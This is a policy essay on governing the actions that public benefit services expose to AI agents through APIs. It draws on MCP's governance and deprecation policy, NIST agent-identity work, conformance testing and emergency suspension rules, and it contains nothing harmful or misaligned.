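Eight people lead Model Context Protocol, according to its governance rules. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and appoint or remove the six core maintainers. The core group meets every two weeks to vote on proposals. Members hold their seats as individuals, and no company has a reserved place. One of the original reasons for this rule, published with the governance proposal, was to prevent any single organisation from capturing the project.

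The rule has not produced a very varied group. When Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April 2026, both lead maintainers worked for Anthropic, the AI company that released the protocol. Three of the core maintainers came from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026).

A government can submit a technical proposal like anyone else, but it has no seat. Only a lead maintainer could propose the rule change needed to create one. Two-thirds of the core maintainers would have to approve the change after at least five days for comment, and the Linux Foundation company that holds the project would also have to approve it.

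The wider foundation handles the money, and its governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects. The foundation began in December 2025, when Anthropic contributed MCP, Block contributed its open-source agent, goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By April 2026 it had more than 170 member organisations (Ashley, 2026, *MCP Dev Summit 2026*). In 2025, Google gave the Linux Foundation a related protocol, Agent2Agent, which agents use to communicate with one another.

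Ashley also reports that the maintainers do not plan to extend MCP into identity, governance or observability (monitoring what systems do). This limit suits public services because software engineers at four technology companies are well placed to decide how an agent reads a list, but have no authority over benefit claims and no particular knowledge of them.

A law that names "withdraw" can define the action, the receipt and the legal effect, but it should leave a technical document to express them in MCP, OpenAPI or whatever replaces them. The Australian standard lists MCP and Agent2Agent among four "emerging" protocols, and some of these may not last as long as a benefit regulation.

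### What public standards bodies are doing

Public standards bodies have so far concentrated on security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST mainly wants to help industry write standards, and none of this work covers which actions a service must offer.

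NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) describes a possible demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the project does not cover access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages may. A benefit office needs help with such agents, because a claimant's agent comes from outside and the office may never have dealt with its developer.

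In its reply to a NIST request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that agents need fine-grained answers from organisations' access systems, which are still maturing.

Work on agent identity was still in progress in the autumn. On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agent identity and delegation in several sessions at its 127th meeting. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) draws on those sessions to argue that knowing which software made a request reveals little about whether a service should allow it.

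### Version numbers and notice before removal

Somebody has to maintain the list after the first version, as MCP's maintainers learned with their own protocol. They added a way to send requests in batches in March 2025 and removed it less than three months later, without a notice period. They had also called another feature "deprecated" without giving a removal date.

The lifecycle policy that Model Context Protocol has since adopted works as follows:

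1. Someone proposes in public to deprecate a feature, which means marking it for eventual removal. The proposal gives the reason and names a replacement, or states that developers do not need one.
2. The maintainers mark the feature as deprecated in the next release of the specification. Any replacement must work by then.
3. A public page lists the feature with its earliest removal date, at least twelve months after that release.
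4. The maintainers may then remove it, or leave it in place for longer.

MCP's twelve-month policy covers only the protocol's own features, so a benefit office could delete its "withdraw" tool overnight without violating the policy. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) nevertheless presents the twelve months as a guarantee for companies that build on the protocol.

Nwodo (2026), in *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It*, argues that organisations should apply a deprecation policy like MCP's to their own tools. Teams often add a newer version of a tool and leave the old one running, which then gives slightly wrong answers that nobody notices. Nwodo wants every tool to have a named owner, a version number and, once a replacement exists, a published end date. The essay relies on professional experience and includes no figures, but the remedy takes little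 effort.

A public service needs different rules for changing an action and for removing it. Suppose the office decides to require a reason for each withdrawal. It can publish version 2 of the action on 1 March 2027 and accept version 1 until at least 1 March 2028, which gives developers time to adapt. But it should not remove "withdraw" entirely, even with a year's notice, while claimants still have a legal right to withdraw.

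Each version of the definition should also include the dates on which each rule starts and ends, as well as the version number. Suppose a new regulation lets people withdraw up to a week after the decision, but only for claims lodged from 6 April. The inputs stay the same, so a developer might see no reason for a new version. But an agent dealing with a claim lodged on 5 April has to apply the old deadline.

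Notice has to reach the people who maintain agents. The MCP policy requires the main software libraries to mark deprecated features, but it states that developers who neither use those libraries nor read the list of changes get no warning. A benefit office could put the end date in every receipt, where the agent would read it.

### Conformance tests and unmet requests

Since July 2026, a change to the MCP standard cannot become final without a matching test, according to Nwodo. The GovStack catalogue would similarly reject services that fail automated tests. For "withdraw", a useful set would test the law as well as the message format:

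| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Withdraw a claim with no decision | The claim ends and the receipt shows when the request arrived |
| Send the same request again | The same receipt comes back |
| Withdraw a claim after the decision | "Already decided", with the way to appeal |
| Use a mandate that covers only lodging | A refusal that names the missing permission |
| Send a request at 10:02, before a decision at 10:05 | The withdrawal stands |
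| Withdraw a joint claim for one partner | The office seeks any other agreement the law requires |

One successful run can easily miss an intermittent fault. If 2% of withdrawals fail at random, 50 test calls have about a 36% chance of missing the fault (0.98⁵⁰), and 150 calls have about a 5% chance. The tests therefore need to run regularly and after every change to the office's software.

Tests cannot reveal an action that nobody thought to include, so the office also needs a record of requests it could not meet. Counting "Unknown tool" errors is not enough, because a good agent sees that "withdraw" is missing from the list and never makes the call. The office would therefore see fewer errors as agents improve.

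A "refer to a person" action would capture more of these requests. In GovStack's handover procedure, the agent's ticket includes the transaction history and the reason the agent stopped. The office could publish a monthly count of such tickets by benefit, stage and missing action. It should count claims instead of messages, so that an agent retrying 30 times does not look like 30 people.

The published record should leave out people's names and their reasons for making a request. Flanagan warns that agents' requests may reveal more than a list of visited websites would, because they can show what a person is trying to do and under what constraints. To justify a new action, the office need only publish "wanted to withdraw a claim under assessment", without adding that the claimant was leaving a violent partner.

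### Emergency suspension

MCP's maintainers can shorten the twelve-month notice period when a feature presents an active security risk, but they must still give at least 90 days' notice. That is too slow for a benefit office, which would need to switch off an action within minutes if thieves used stolen credentials to withdraw other people's claims.

It also needs a reason to switch it back on. A suspension rule for public services could have four parts, which are again a synthesis:

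- An official on duty can suspend the action immediately, and must publish the time and a general reason.
- The suspension ends after 72 hours unless an outside regulator extends it, by no more than 14 days at a time.
- The office accepts withdrawals another way in the meantime and honours the time at which it received each notice.
- Within 30 days of the end, the office publishes a review that covers what happened, how many people it affected and whether a milder measure would have worked.

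Suppose the office suspends the "withdraw" action on Friday evening and a claimant sends her notice through the backup route on Saturday. The backup route is less convenient, but she still has the right to withdraw, so an official who opens the case on Monday must treat the claim as having been withdrawn on Saturday.

An office that saves money or effort through a suspension should need an outside regulator's approval to renew it. A regulator with little technical knowledge might approve every extension, so the regulator should publish how many it has granted and refused.

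### A request to add "withdraw"

Suppose an advice charity has 40 clients whose agents lodged benefit claims and then could not withdraw them. The charity asks for a "withdraw" action to be added to the API. The outcome of this request depends on who controls the list.

If the benefit office writes the list alone, the charity sends it a letter asking for the action. A willing office could connect the action to its existing process within weeks. But the office need not answer, and a manager may leave the request waiting behind work that ministers have asked for. The charity then has no refusal to challenge. Going to court may not help if the law lets the office choose its electronic channels, as regulation 31 does. If the office does build the action, a later manager can remove it.

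Under a statutory designation like Australia's, the charity has to persuade a minister, provided the act covers benefit offices. The request can stall at the analysis, the consultation, the declaration or the technical standards, and the minister may never start the process, as has happened in Australia so far. Richards counts four policy and regulatory bodies administering the Australian scheme, each with its own staff, so a question about joint claims could pass between several of them.

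The charity should also expect objections about cost. When the Australian Treasury consulted on its draft law in 2022, most submissions expressed cautious support. But according to Richards, the telecoms company Optus objected that nobody had identified a clear benefit or estimated the cost to industry. Forty cases would not be enough to answer that objection, so the charity would need to estimate how many claimants want to withdraw and what they lose when they cannot. If the charity succeeds, the office will have a duty that a court can enforce.

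A divided arrangement gives each task to one institution and sets a time limit. The limits here are illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | Limit | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the request and the evidence | Central digital unit | 5 days | The unit decides that it is out of scope |
| Accept, or refuse with reasons | Benefit office | 30 days | The office refuses because of the cost |
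| Settle any dispute | Regulator | 60 days | The regulator lacks staff, or the office goes to court |
| Fix the legal meaning | Minister, from the office's draft | 45 days | Nobody can agree on joint claims |
| Write the technical definition | Central unit and benefit office | 30 days | They disagree about how the claimant confirms |
| Build | Benefit office | 120 days | Old software, or no budget |
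| Test | Standards body | 20 days | The action fails |

The process takes up to 310 days, or 250 if the office accepts the request. A willing office acting alone would be faster, but this process lets the charity go straight to the regulator if a deadline passes without a reply. If joint claims cause the delay, the minister can approve "withdraw" for single claimants first.

Long delays are most likely at the building stage, because setting a time limit does not fund the programming. In the earlier example of 100 claims, adding "withdraw" saved citizens £30 per claim and cost the office £1 per claim. If the software costs £200,000, also an invented figure, the net gain of £29 per claim covers it after about 6,900 claims. But the entire gain goes to claimants, so the office only loses money. A central fund to pay for new actions would remove that reason for delay.

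The arrangement also needs a law that gives the regulator power to settle disputes. Without it, the central unit could still publish requests and replies, which would embarrass an office that ignored them. Legislators would have to pass the law only once, whereas designating each action separately would send the charity back to the minister every time.

### Should the office or an outsider write the list?

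The best argument for leaving the list to public bodies is that they have to deal with its mistakes. If a withdrawal ends the wrong claim, the benefit office has to find the error, restore the payments and answer to ministers and the courts. An outside author has none of these duties. It may also misunderstand how one action affects another, as when a Universal Credit claim ended a family's older benefits. And when several institutions share the work, each can blame the others. Richards's account of the Australian scheme partly supports this concern, because the act left later rules to resolve conflicts with existing laws.

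Dividing the tasks addresses part of this argument, because the office still drafts the legal meaning, builds the action and runs it. The office loses only the power to leave out, without explanation, something the law already allows. The danger of shared blame remains, so each task needs one institution to make the final decision. If a test misses a fault, the standards body should be responsible for the test, but the office should still correct the claim.

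The best argument for having someone outside the benefit office write the list is that the office is a party to the dealings with claimants and can gain from keeping the list short. Pattison and colleagues would put limits on commercial platforms, and the case for such limits is stronger for a benefit office because claimants cannot leave it. Governments also have reason not to wait. According to the essay on Apolitical, the choices they make now about data, APIs and identity will limit what they can do later.

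Public bodies can reply that outsiders also have interests. AI companies want more actions on the list because that makes their products more useful, and a standards body may depend on those companies for money or experts. Unlike the chair of a standards body, an elected minister answers to voters for the benefit system. These are strong objections to letting an outsider write the whole list, but weak objections to a legal minimum. Parliament could require every office to offer electronically whatever claimants may already do by letter or telephone, and let each office add other actions.

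Legislators who are not ready to set a minimum could begin with disclosure. Pattison and colleagues consider transparency the most plausible subject for legislation on agent access. They describe their ideas as close to the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026. For public services, a disclosure law could require each office to publish the actions that claimants may legally take but that its API does not offer, with a reason for each omission.
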